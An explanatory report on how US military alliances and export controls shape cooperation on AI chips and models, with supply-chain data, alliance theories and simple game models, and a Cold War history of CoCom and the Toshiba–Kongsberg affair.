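# How security alliances shape international cooperation on advanced AI

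## What do military alliances have to do with AI?

A military alliance is an agreement between states to help defend one another. Alliances matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because no state makes everything that advanced AI needs, and several of the states that make the scarcest parts are allies of the United States. South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory inside AI chips. A Dutch firm builds the only machines that can print the finest circuits. American firms design most of the chips and own most of the data centres that run them. But if the US government wants to keep this technology from China, it needs help from other governments, many of which rely on American forces for their defence.

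American allies depend on the United States for chips and AI models as well as protection, which gives them reasons both to cooperate with Washington and to worry about relying on it. An ally may fear abandonment, in which the United States fails to give the support it promised, or entrapment, in which the ally is drawn into an American conflict against its will. Much of the bargaining between Washington and its allies concerns compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models) and frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time).

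### From chip design to data centre

Most AI chip designs are American. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, covers the five largest designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States, and Huawei in China. Because chips differ so much in speed, Epoch AI counts compute in "H100-equivalents". It divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Real performance can differ from these specifications, but the measure allows rough comparisons between firms and countries.

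Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Gizmodo puts its share nearer 90% for graphics processors alone, the type of chip Nvidia specialises in, which excludes the other types that Google and Amazon design. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in compute.

None of the four American designers owns a factory that can make its most advanced chips. These factories use lithography, which prints circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the Dutch firm ASML makes the only machines that print with it, according to Reuters' *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026). This makes EUV lithography a chokepoint, meaning a stage of a supply chain so concentrated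 that whoever controls it can cut others off. Japanese firms supply other chipmaking equipment. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, by the MIT researcher Park (2026), singles out three suppliers: Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. All three have defence treaties with the United States.

The wafers pass through a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for South Korea's Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). A separate count by TrendForce, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), is within a percentage point of Counterpoint's for the second quarter. These totals include chips for phones and many other products. TSMC's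 share is even higher for leading AI chips, almost all of which it makes, as Stanford HAI found.

A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so chip firms place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it (Epoch AI, *AI chip components documentation*). Two South Korean firms lead the HBM market. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of it and Samsung 33%, while the American firm Micron had 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Share has shifted between the two Korean firms, but their combined share held at 79% for the previous four quarters before rising to 83%. China's CXMT grew from 4% to 10% of the ordinary memory market in a year, but it does not appear in the HBM figures.

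Manufacturers still have to join the processor and memory into one unit, a step called packaging. The Taipei journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. This makes the chips easier to trace, because most of them leave Taiwan through customs. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, but many of its chips are weaker models.

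Most of this hardware sits in very large data centres. In July 2026, more than 60 were running or under construction, with combined compute equal to roughly 12 million H100s. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that China had only three of the top 60. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

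Models follow a similar pattern. For 2025, Stanford HAI counted 50 notable AI models from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France and Canada. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so these figures probably overstate the smaller producers' role in frontier AI.

National labels like these are a simplification, because a firm can have its headquarters in one country and its factories in another, giving the two governments different kinds of influence over it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) records both for 47 countries and territories, dividing the supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centre capacity. Swiss companies take part in nine of these elements, but only one of the nine takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam is the reverse, with one element through its own firms and four on its territory.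 TSMC, a Taiwanese company, now also operates across borders in this way, as its expanded American operations began running in 2025. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a headquarters nor a factory is proof of government control. About a third of the 137 elements appear in none of the 117 policy documents they reviewed, so some governments may have leverage that they have overlooked in their own strategies.

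China has leverage too. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that China has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and that more than 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy originates there. On balance, China is still more vulnerable than the United States. Epoch AI modelled the effects of a Taiwan crisis and of a break in trade, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

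### Who is allied with whom

The United States has one large alliance in Europe and North America, separate treaties in the Pacific, and some narrower arrangements for intelligence and military technology, but no single alliance that covers all these suppliers.

| Arrangement | Members | What the members have agreed |
|---|---|---|
| NATO (1949) | The United States, Canada and 30 European states, among them the Netherlands, Germany, France, Britain and Turkey | To treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all |
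| US–Japan treaty (1960) | The United States and Japan | To act against an armed attack on territory under Japanese administration |
| US–South Korea treaty (1953) | The United States and South Korea | To act against an armed attack on either in the Pacific area |
| US–Philippines treaty (1951) | The United States and the Philippines | To act against an armed attack on either in the Pacific area |
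| ANZUS (1951) | Australia, New Zealand and the United States, which suspended its obligations to New Zealand in 1986 | To act against an armed attack on any of them in the Pacific area |
| Five Eyes (from 1946) | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States | To share intelligence, with no defence pledge |
| AUKUS (2021) | Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States | To supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines (Pillar I) and develop other advanced military technology together, including AI (Pillar II), with no defence pledge |

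Even the defence pledges leave allies some discretion. Each NATO member decides what action it considers necessary after an attack, and under the Pacific treaties each state acts according to its own constitutional processes. The treaties require very little on trade. NATO's founding treaty and the US–Japan treaty both commit their parties to seek to eliminate conflict in their international economic policies, but neither provides a way to enforce this. No ally has a treaty duty to stop selling chipmaking machines to China at Washington's request.

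Taiwan, the most important link in the chain, has no defence treaty. The United States ended its treaty with Taiwan at the start of 1980, after recognising the government in Beijing. Under a 1979 American law, the Taiwan Relations Act, the United States supplies Taiwan with defensive weapons and maintains its own capacity to resist force against the island. The act does not commit American forces to fight, and presidents have mostly been vague about whether they would send them.

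India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are also outside the treaty system. They are partners of the United States, which means they cooperate with it on security but, unlike treaty allies, have no mutual-defence treaty with it in force. The United States calls both countries "major defense partners", a status that eases military cooperation but carries no promise of protection. India avoids formal alliances as a matter of policy. The UAE hosts American forces and is building large data centres that use American chips. Partners can matter as much as allies in AI, and Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains launched in December 2025, includes both allies and partners.

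### Export controls

The main legal tool for keeping AI technology from a rival is the export control, a law that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. These laws usually cover dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. AI chips are dual-use because the same processor can run a customer-service chatbot or help pick out targets in satellite images. Inspecting a chip doesn't tell a government which way it will be used.

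Export controls can apply to a product or to a buyer. A product control sets a technical threshold, such as a chip's processing speed, and requires a licence for anything above it. A buyer control requires a licence for sales to particular companies or a class of companies, and it can cover their sites in other countries. In May 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department issued guidance on when advanced computing exports need a licence if they are going to sites outside China that belong to companies headquartered in China, as Park describes.

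Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States also applies export controls to some foreign-made goods produced with US technology, even if they never enter the United States. A foundry in Taiwan that uses American software and equipment may therefore need an American licence to sell certain chips to a Chinese customer. The rule lets Washington act without an ally's consent, though it works less well where a product contains little American technology or where local officials do not help enforce it.

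An ally that wants to help may lack the legal power to restrict exports. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared the export laws of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan with the powers the United States uses against China's chip industry. It treats legal authority as one ingredient of effective controls, alongside the capacity to enforce them and the willingness to act. An alliance mostly affects willingness and does little to build enforcement capacity, such as trained customs officers.

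Weak enforcement in one place can undo strict rules in another. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that when countries act alone, gaps open between their national export controls, and circumvention tends to happen there. Trade records offer a likely example. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The mismatch is large, but it isn't proof, since trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. Malaysia is not an American treaty ally, so controls that included only allies would have left it out.

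### Denying, sharing and making rules

Governments that cooperate on AI may be doing any of three different things, and an alliance does not help equally with each.

Denial, or keeping a technology from a rival, requires every important supplier to take part, because a buyer refused by one will turn to another. The number of governments needed depends on the stage of the supply chain. Dutch consent is nearly enough for EUV machines, while high-bandwidth memory requires both South Korea and the United States to agree. Epoch AI estimates that without access to foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Park concludes that the United States cannot substantially slow China's progress without the allies that make memory and chipmaking equipment. He adds that the costs are uneven, since some of those allies' firms depend heavily on Chinese customers.

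Sharing means giving allies access to chips, models, intelligence or joint military projects. It is easier to begin than denial because two states can start without waiting for anyone else. But each new member is another place from which secrets or hardware could leak. The benefits are also uneven when one country owns most of what there is to share. Some analysts want allies to build more of it together. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), for example, argues that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Until allies build more together, those that rent American computing power depend on American goodwill.

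Rule-making means agreeing on how states and companies may build and use AI, for example by requiring tests for dangerous capabilities before a model's release. Which countries need to take part depends on the danger. Allies can set common standards for their own armed forces without involving anyone else. But a rule against releasing models that help people make biological weapons would cover only some of the developers able to release one if it left out China.

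The same policy can serve more than one of these aims. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration withdrew in 2025, offered trusted allies broader access to American technology and tightened restrictions on countries that might pass it on. The aims can also conflict. If an ally helps deny chips to China, the Chinese government may be less willing to discuss common rules, but refusing to help may make the United States less willing to share technology with that ally.

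## What does alliance theory predict?

Scholars have long disagreed about why states form alliances, who pays for them and what one ally can demand of another. Five theories from that debate are relevant to AI. The oldest, from 1966, explains why small NATO members spent so little on defence. The newest, from 2019, explains how the United States turned banking networks and the internet into sources of power over other states. None of the five is about AI, so applying them to chips and AI models is extrapolation, and each needs a prediction that later evidence could contradict.

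### Abandonment and entrapment

When a state's ally gets into a dispute, the state has to decide whether to back it. Snyder argued in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) that both choices carry a risk. Support may encourage the ally to take a harder line, which increases the danger of entrapment. Holding back reduces that danger, but the ally may decide that the alliance is worth little, which makes abandonment more likely.

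How a state chooses depends on how much it needs the alliance. Snyder distinguishes direct dependence, needing a partner's help against an attack, from indirect dependence, having a strategic interest in the partner's survival. During the Cold War, Western Europe depended directly on the United States, which depended on Western Europe only indirectly, because it wanted to contain Soviet power. This gave Washington the stronger bargaining position, but its leverage was limited because it would also have suffered if an ally had fallen.

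Relations with allies also limit what a state can do with its adversaries. Before 1914, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, realised that Britain's closer ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany. He did little about it because he feared that the two countries would abandon Britain if he tried to conciliate Germany. Snyder thought this problem was worse in a world of several great powers, where allies can change sides, than in Cold War Europe, where they had few alternatives. It is unclear which the present resembles more. The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in AI, but many American allies trade heavily with China, which they never did with the Soviet Union.

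Snyder confined this part of his argument to Europe and noted that alliances elsewhere work somewhat differently. Victor Cha later used Snyder's terms to explain relations between Japan and South Korea, and Rubin (2026), in *High, Dry and Allied*, sees the same risk of abandonment for Australia, Japan and the Philippines as for NATO's European members.

Suppose Washington asks an ally to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. If the ally agrees, it shows it is a useful partner, but China may retaliate, and the ally sides more closely with Washington in a conflict it would prefer to avoid. If it refuses, it risks losing American goodwill. Snyder's theory predicts that the allies that depend most on American protection will go furthest in meeting the request. It also predicts that they will look for ways to comply that provoke Beijing less, such as export rules that don't name any country.

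The fear of entrapment may exceed the actual danger. According to RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, scholars have found no war that the United States fought because its commitment had emboldened an ally to take risks. One reason may be that Washington attached conditions to its promises when it saw that danger. But that record concerns the strongest member of each alliance. A country that hosts American bases near Taiwan has a different problem, because if Washington chose to join a war there, China might attack the host country too.

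### Free riding

Allies may agree on a goal and still disagree about who should pay for it. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, treated defence as a collective good. Forces that deter an attack on one member usually deter attacks on the others at little extra cost, and a member that does not contribute is difficult to exclude from this protection. Each government therefore has a reason to free ride, or benefit from what its allies provide without paying a proportionate share.

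A small model shows how far this can go. Let G be the alliance's total effort and g_i the amount that ally i contributes, at a cost of 1 per unit. The ally's net gain is

v_i × ln(G) − g_i

where v_i measures how much it values the common effort. The natural logarithm, ln, builds in diminishing returns, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. One more unit is worth v_i/G to ally i, which stops contributing once that falls below the cost of 1. On its own, it would therefore choose G = v_i.

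Suppose a larger ally has v = 10 and a smaller one has v = 3. Alone, the larger would supply 10 units and the smaller 3. In an alliance, the larger ally still supplies 10, and an eleventh unit would be worth only about 0.3 to the smaller ally, so it supplies nothing. Together, they value one more unit at 13/G, so their joint optimum is 13 units. The alliance's total is therefore 3 units too low, and the larger ally supplies all of it.

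The missing 3 units would be worth about 2.6 to the larger ally and 0.8 to the smaller. Neither would pay the full cost of 3 alone, although together they would gain 0.4. Olson and Zeckhauser propose splitting the cost of additional units in proportion to each ally's benefits. The larger ally would pay about 2.3 and the smaller 0.7, and both would gain a little. But if the smaller ally had to pay its proportionate share of all 13 units, instead of only the last 3, it would be worse off than when it contributed nothing.

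A "larger" ally here is one that values the common effort more, which depends only partly on income. A small country on the enemy's border may value defence more than a richer one far away. The complete free riding in this example also depends on the simplifying assumption that allies do not change their spending as they become richer or poorer. Olson and Zeckhauser found that the imbalance is less extreme without that assumption, and that it can disappear during an all-out war, when states put nearly everything they have into defence.

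Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on NATO's 1964 budgets. Among the 14 members with armed forces, the correlation between national income and the share of it spent on defence was 0.49, which is statistically significant but moderate. The United States spent 9% and Luxembourg 1.7%. This is one year of data from a small group of countries, and the American budget also paid for forces in Asia that had little to do with NATO.

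Portugal was an exception, spending 7.7% despite being one of the poorest members. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, so its army served a national purpose as well as a common one. Economists later developed this idea into the "joint product" model, which *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler, 1993) describes. In this model, the same spending produces both private and shared benefits, and members are less tempted to free ride when the private benefit is larger.

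AI spending also mixes private and collective benefits. A data centre brings its host country jobs and computing power, so a government has reasons to support one whatever its allies do. Keeping advanced chips from China is closer to a collective good, because every state that worries about Chinese military AI benefits, including those that gave up no sales. Published research on testing models for dangerous capabilities is another example. The theory therefore predicts that allies will underprovide chip controls and safety research more than they underprovide data centres.

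Distrust could even increase allies' total effort. Olson and Zeckhauser noticed that allies suspicious of one another may keep bigger armies, so the alliance has larger forces but coordinates them less well. Allies that doubt the United States might likewise build more of their own AI infrastructure, with some duplication.

### What the stronger ally gets in return

In the free-riding example, the larger ally supplies 10 units with or without the smaller one. It gains nothing from the alliance, so the model does not explain why it would want one. Morrow (1991), in *Alliances and Asymmetry*, proposed that unequal allies exchange different things. The weaker state gains security, meaning a better chance of keeping what it already has. In return, it gives up some autonomy, or freedom to pursue its own aims, in ways that help the stronger state pursue its aims. For example, it might provide military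 bases or follow the stronger state's foreign policy. Turney (2017) describes a similar exchange, in which the stronger state extends the reach of its foreign policy and the weaker state receives a guarantee of protection.

Such bargains seem durable. Among the alliances Morrow examined, unequal ones lasted longer on average than equal ones in both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. They also became relatively more common, rising from 16 of 42 alliances in the nineteenth century to 60 of 122 in the twentieth. Unequal alliances may last longer because a great power can usually continue to offer protection and a small state can usually continue to offer a base, whereas two equals who pool their armies may part when one no longer needs the other. Still, duration does not prove that an exchange of autonomy for security holds these alliances together, since a weak state may stay only because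 it has no alternative.

In exchange for protection, the weaker ally could adopt American export controls on AI or keep Chinese equipment out of its data centres. It could also build its public services on American models, which would make it harder to defy Washington later. The theory implies that an ally's willingness to accept American direction on technology should rise and fall with its need for protection, so it should decline if the ally strengthens its own forces or faces less of a threat. Japan does not fit this prediction easily, because it has continued to make concessions while taking on more of the military work of its alliance with the United States over the decades.

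### Trade among allies

Trade makes both sides richer, and a richer state can afford a larger army. This effect is called a security externality because the buyer and seller leave it out of the price, and the political scientist Joanne Gowa built a theory of alliances and trade on it. Selling to a rival helps pay for forces that may one day threaten the seller, while selling to an ally strengthens the seller's own side. The theory therefore predicts that governments will be more willing to open their markets to allies than to other states.

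The evidence for this is mixed. *Defense Pacts and International Trade* (Long, 2003) described the theory as the most prominent account of how alliances affect trade, but noted that earlier studies had reached inconsistent results. This may be because the term "alliance" covers commitments of different strengths. A promise to defend a partner gives more reassurance than a promise to stay neutral or consult, so defence pacts might increase trade where looser agreements do not.

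The type of product may also matter. *Alliances, Imperfect Markets, and Major-Power Trade* (Gowa and Mansfield 2004) extended the theory to markets in which a few large firms have an advantage over smaller ones. The chip market is an example. A new chip factory can cost tens of billions of dollars, and its owner needs foreign customers for many years to recover that money. The investment is safer if those customers are in allied countries, whose governments are less likely to break off trade.

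The security effect should be stronger for AI chips than for most goods. Selling shoes to a rival helps its armed forces only by making the country slightly richer, while an AI chip can run military software. The theory therefore predicts generous exports of chips and models to allies. It does not easily explain why Washington would deny them to a loyal ally, unless the ally might leak the technology or Washington wants to stay ahead of its allies as well as its rivals.

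### Hubs and chokepoints

Gowa's theory concerns what pairs of states gain from trading with each other. Farrell and Newman (2019) looked instead at the global networks that carry money, data and goods. They coined the term "weaponised interdependence", which Drezner (2020) defines in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

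Networks of this kind tend to become lopsided without anyone planning it. New users join the hub that already has the most users, which makes it more attractive to later ones. European and American banks started SWIFT, the system that banks use to send each other payment instructions, in 1973 to replace telegrams and telex. By 2016 it linked about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank that lost access to it would have found international business very difficult.

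A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can make the company running it obey. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, so the United States and its European allies could use both effects as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could gather information even when allies objected, because so much traffic passed through its territory. But it lacked the institutions to order internet companies to shut other countries out.

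Some markets have no hub to control, such as oil, which has so many sellers that no single government can cut a buyer off. AI supply chains look more like SWIFT, at least at their narrowest points. ASML, which has a monopoly on EUV machines, is a hub in an allied country. The foreign direct product rule is the kind of legal institution that Farrell and Newman have in mind, since it applies to factories abroad. Frontier models that run in American data centres may offer even more control, because their operators can withdraw access immediately, while a machine already in a Chinese factory stays there.

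Using this kind of power can weaken it. Farrell and Newman observed that the initial American decision to cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE out of global supply chains seemed to have made Beijing reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. They worried more about allies, because European states control some of the hubs and could credibly build alternatives to others, so their defection would damage American power more than a rival's withdrawal. In 2019 European states still gained more from the system than they lost, which gave them a reason to stay.

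The theory explains why allies build alternatives better than it predicts when they will. Farrell and Newman call their two case studies a test of plausibility, and the cases concern finance and data, where switching providers can be quicker than building a chip industry. An ally might spend a decade resenting its dependence on American chips and still have no alternative.

### Why an ally might sell to a rival anyway

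In the free-riding model, the larger ally can make up for what the smaller one fails to contribute. It cannot do this with export controls when both countries make similar products, because China can buy from either.

Suppose an American firm and an allied firm make similar machines. China's access to them harms the United States by 10 and the ally by 3, whichever country makes the sale. If only one country sells, it earns 6, and if both sell, each earns 3. In each cell below, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the ally's.

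| | Ally holds back | Ally sells |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 3 |
| **United States sells** | −4, −3 | −7, 0 |

The ally does better by selling, whatever the United States does. It gets 3 instead of 0 if the United States holds back, and 0 instead of −3 if the United States sells. The United States would prefer to hold back if it could count on the ally to do the same. Because it cannot, it also sells to limit its loss to 7, and China gets the machines.

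This game resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each have a reason to cheat although both would gain from cooperating. Here, however, only the United States gains from an agreement, because the ally gets 0 whether both sell or both hold back. Repeating the game does not solve the problem. If the ally broke an agreement and the United States responded by selling from then on, the ally would keep its one-time gain of 3 and afterwards be no worse off than if it had complied.

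Washington therefore has to offer or threaten something from outside the market. It could compensate the ally for holding back with money, access to AI models or help with a weapons programme. The compensation would have to be worth more than 3, which is what the ally gains by breaking the agreement, and Washington would be willing to offer as much as 7, which is what it loses when both sell. Alternatively, Washington could threaten a penalty. The ally would have to believe the threat, and the penalty would have to outweigh its gain of 3.

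An alliance lets the United States penalize an ally by reducing its protection. Suppose the ally values American protection at 10. It thinks it has an 80% chance of receiving that protection if it holds back its exports, but only a 40% chance if it sells. Selling therefore lowers the expected value of protection from 8 to 4. That loss of 4 is more than the 3 it would earn from selling, so it holds back.

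If the ally loses confidence in the United States and halves both estimates, to 40% and 20%, the expected penalty falls to 2 and the ally sells. Washington would have to add a payment of more than 1 to restore restraint. Weaker protection makes cooperation on export controls more expensive because the ally has less to lose.

But uncertainty can also help Washington. If the ally still expected an 80% chance of protection when it complied, but only 10% when it did not, the penalty would rise to 7. Snyder similarly wrote that a vague commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally, while a firm one does more to deter an adversary. Doubt gives an ally a reason to comply if it fears punishment for disloyalty, but not if it expects the United States to abandon everyone.

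Washington's threat to abandon an ally is not very credible because, as Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out, a large power also loses if an enemy overruns its ally. Tariffs or delayed arms sales would hurt the United States less, so threats to use them may be easier to believe. Washington can also use the chokepoints that Farrell and Newman describe, for instance by refusing licences for American components that the allied firm needs. This pressure does not depend on whether the ally trusts American protection.

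The numbers in this example are invented, and the result depends especially on how much China's access harms the ally. If that harm were greater than 6, the ally would hold back without any payment, as long as the United States did too. Much of the diplomacy over export controls can be understood as an attempt to raise allies' estimates of this harm by persuading them that Chinese AI threatens them as well.

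### Values, institutions and companies

Most of these theories treat a state as a single actor that calculates its own security or income. Constructivist scholars argue that alliances can also rest on shared identities and norms. As Rubin explains, they think a government may keep a promise because it considers this the right thing for an ally to do, without calculating whether it benefits. In the export control example, such an ally might give up its 3 because it regards arming a partner's rival as a betrayal.

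Snyder anticipated part of this objection. He accepted that Western Europe and the United States had cultural and ideological ties, but argued that European security interests would have produced the same alliance without them. This is hard to test in NATO, where values and interests mostly favor the same partnerships. Cases where they diverge are more informative. The United Arab Emirates shares some American security interests but is not a democracy, while Switzerland is a democracy outside any military alliance. If values matter independently of interests, Switzerland should find it easier to obtain sensitive AI technology than its lack of an alliance would suggest.

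Institutions can also affect whether states cooperate. Allies have committees, shared procedures for handling secrets and officials who know each other, all of which make a new agreement easier to reach and monitor. During the Cold War, for example, Western governments had a standing committee for export controls, called CoCom. Cooperation may therefore appear where suitable institutions already exist, as among the Five Eyes, even without a defence pledge. The theories of Snyder and Morrow instead suggest that it will appear where dependence is greatest.

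The role of private companies is probably a more serious problem for these theories. Snyder deliberately left domestic politics out of his analysis to keep it simple, but in the export control example the company earns the 6 while the whole country suffers the harm of 3. A company that ignores national security would want to sell even if the harm to its country were 20. Paying the allied government may not satisfy the company unless it receives some of the money. US chip designers also want Chinese customers and may persuade Washington to loosen its own rules.

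Farrell and Newman deal with this better than the others, because in their account businesses create the hubs and governments need legal powers to use them. They also recognise that a government may face strong domestic opposition when it tries. But their theory is mainly about whether a government can direct its companies. They say less about companies that influence the government, or about a laboratory that decides for itself which foreign customers may use its most capable model.

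### Predictions that evidence could contradict

A single case will often fit more than one of these theories, so they are easier to tell apart by the findings that would count against each.

| Theory | Prediction about AI | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment and entrapment (Snyder) | Among suppliers of similar importance, those that depend more on American protection adopt stricter controls on China | How strict an ally's controls are bears no relation to its dependence |
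| Free riding (Olson and Zeckhauser) | Allies with less at stake contribute disproportionately little to chip denial and shared safety research | These allies bear a proportionate share or more, without compensation or pressure |
| Autonomy for security (Morrow) | Allies accept less American direction on technology as their own forces grow stronger | Allies rearm and continue to concede as much as before |
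| Trade among allies (Gowa and Mansfield) | Treaty allies get American chips and models on easier terms than other buyers who are equally able to pay and to prevent leaks | Comparable non-allies get the same terms or better ones |
| Weaponised interdependence (Farrell and Newman) | Washington gets its way where it has legal control over a hub, and allies invest in alternatives after it uses that control against them | Allies comply equally where Washington has no such control, or do not try to diversify after a cut-off |
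| The export control game | An ally with profitable sales to lose holds back only for a payment or under a credible threat, and asks for more when it doubts American protection | An ally that sees little danger to itself gives up those sales with neither |
| Shared values | Democracies cooperate more closely than other states with the same security interests | Political system makes no difference once interests are similar |
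| Company influence | Controls loosen or tighten with the interests of large firms, even when the military threat has not changed | Governments keep to their controls despite heavy losses and lobbying |

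## How did Western allies control technology in the Cold War?

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) traces these controls to NATO's decision in the early 1950s to rely on better technology instead of matching the Soviet bloc in troop numbers. To keep its technological lead, the alliance had to stop its own members from selling that technology to the bloc.

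### A committee without a treaty

CoCom began work in January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. It had 15 by the end of 1953, including Japan, and eventually 17. No treaty bound them. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), members had no legal duty to follow CoCom's decisions, and the committee could not punish those that ignored them.

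CoCom's informality made it easier for some governments to join, because they did not have to defend the controls in public. West German officials believed that CoCom would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it, since France and others would not acknowledge it openly.

American aid helped hold CoCom together at first. In 1949, US aid to Western Europe was worth nearly $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe. A 1951 law, the Battle Act, threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold restricted goods to the Soviet bloc, although Washington never carried out the threat. By 1955, Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid. CoCom lasted almost 40 years after that, so aid cannot fully explain why it held together.

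### Lists and exceptions

CoCom kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods. The industrial list caused most of the arguments because it contained dual-use products such as computers and jet engines. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive items on this list, to sell others only up to a set quantity, and to monitor how buyers used the rest.

By one estimate, the number of embargoed items rose from 86 in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 118 by mid-1958, as tensions eased and European governments pressed for more trade, and was 149 in 1976. These counts show only roughly how strict the embargo was, because one item could cover a single machine or a whole class of machines.

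A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed product could ask its government to request an exception. Members considered these requests every week in Paris, and a single objection was enough to block a sale, but they approved most requests. In 1977, they rejected only 31 of 1,087, and the United States objected to 30 of those.

American firms were also the biggest users of the exceptions procedure, mainly because they led the world in computers. They received 500 of the 1,035 exceptions CoCom approved in 1978. European officials thought this hypocritical, and some suspected Washington of delaying their firms' requests to help American competitors. The Office of Technology Assessment found no firm evidence of deliberate delays and noted that the American review process was slow for everyone. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting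 exceptions, according to the National Academies.

Opinions differ on how much CoCom achieved. It worked "for all intents and purposes", according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) are more doubtful in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. They cite a US defence official's 1978 estimate that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics, but also a Defense Department calculation that Soviet acquisitions of Western technology cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two estimates differ even on the size of the lead, so neither is strong evidence. Soviet factories were also bad at copying and spreading the technology they obtained, which would have held them back even without CoCom.

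### The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair

In 1979, a Soviet trade organisation asked a small Japanese trading company, Wako Koeki, to find a supplier of milling machines for ship propellers. Wako Koeki found Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba. In 1981, Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four machines, each two storeys high, for about $17 million, according to Wicken's *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (1988). Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computerised controls for about $2 million. Toshiba Machine sold four more milling machines in 1983 for $10.7 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

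Whether these sales were legal depended on the number of axes, the separate directions in which a machine can move its cutting tool. Cutting a curved propeller blade requires moving along several at once. CoCom allowed sales of machines that could control two axes simultaneously, but the first four machines had nine axes and the next four had five. Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that it was exporting a two-axis model for an electricity project in Leningrad, and Kongsberg also understated how advanced its equipment was. Customs officers in both countries checked the paperwork but not the machines, and the machines went to a Leningrad shipyard.

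There are two accounts of how the sale came to light, and both could be true. In one, a Wako Koeki employee named Hitori Kumagai lost his job, threatened to expose the sale unless Toshiba paid him, and wrote to CoCom in December 1985 when the company refused. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and combined this with other evidence.

Japan was slow to act. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in a CIA journal, records that Tokyo rejected American complaints twice in 1986, the second time relying on information from Toshiba. Norway began a serious investigation in early 1987, after the United States presented its evidence at a CoCom meeting. Japan began investigating only when the story reached the American press, and then admitted the violation.

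There is little doubt that the sale took place. The Christian Science Monitor reported that lawyers hired by Toshiba to investigate had concluded that Toshiba Machine's top management knowingly authorised it. The damage is much harder to establish. Some American politicians said the machines had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of what it had been. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody could measure it reliably.

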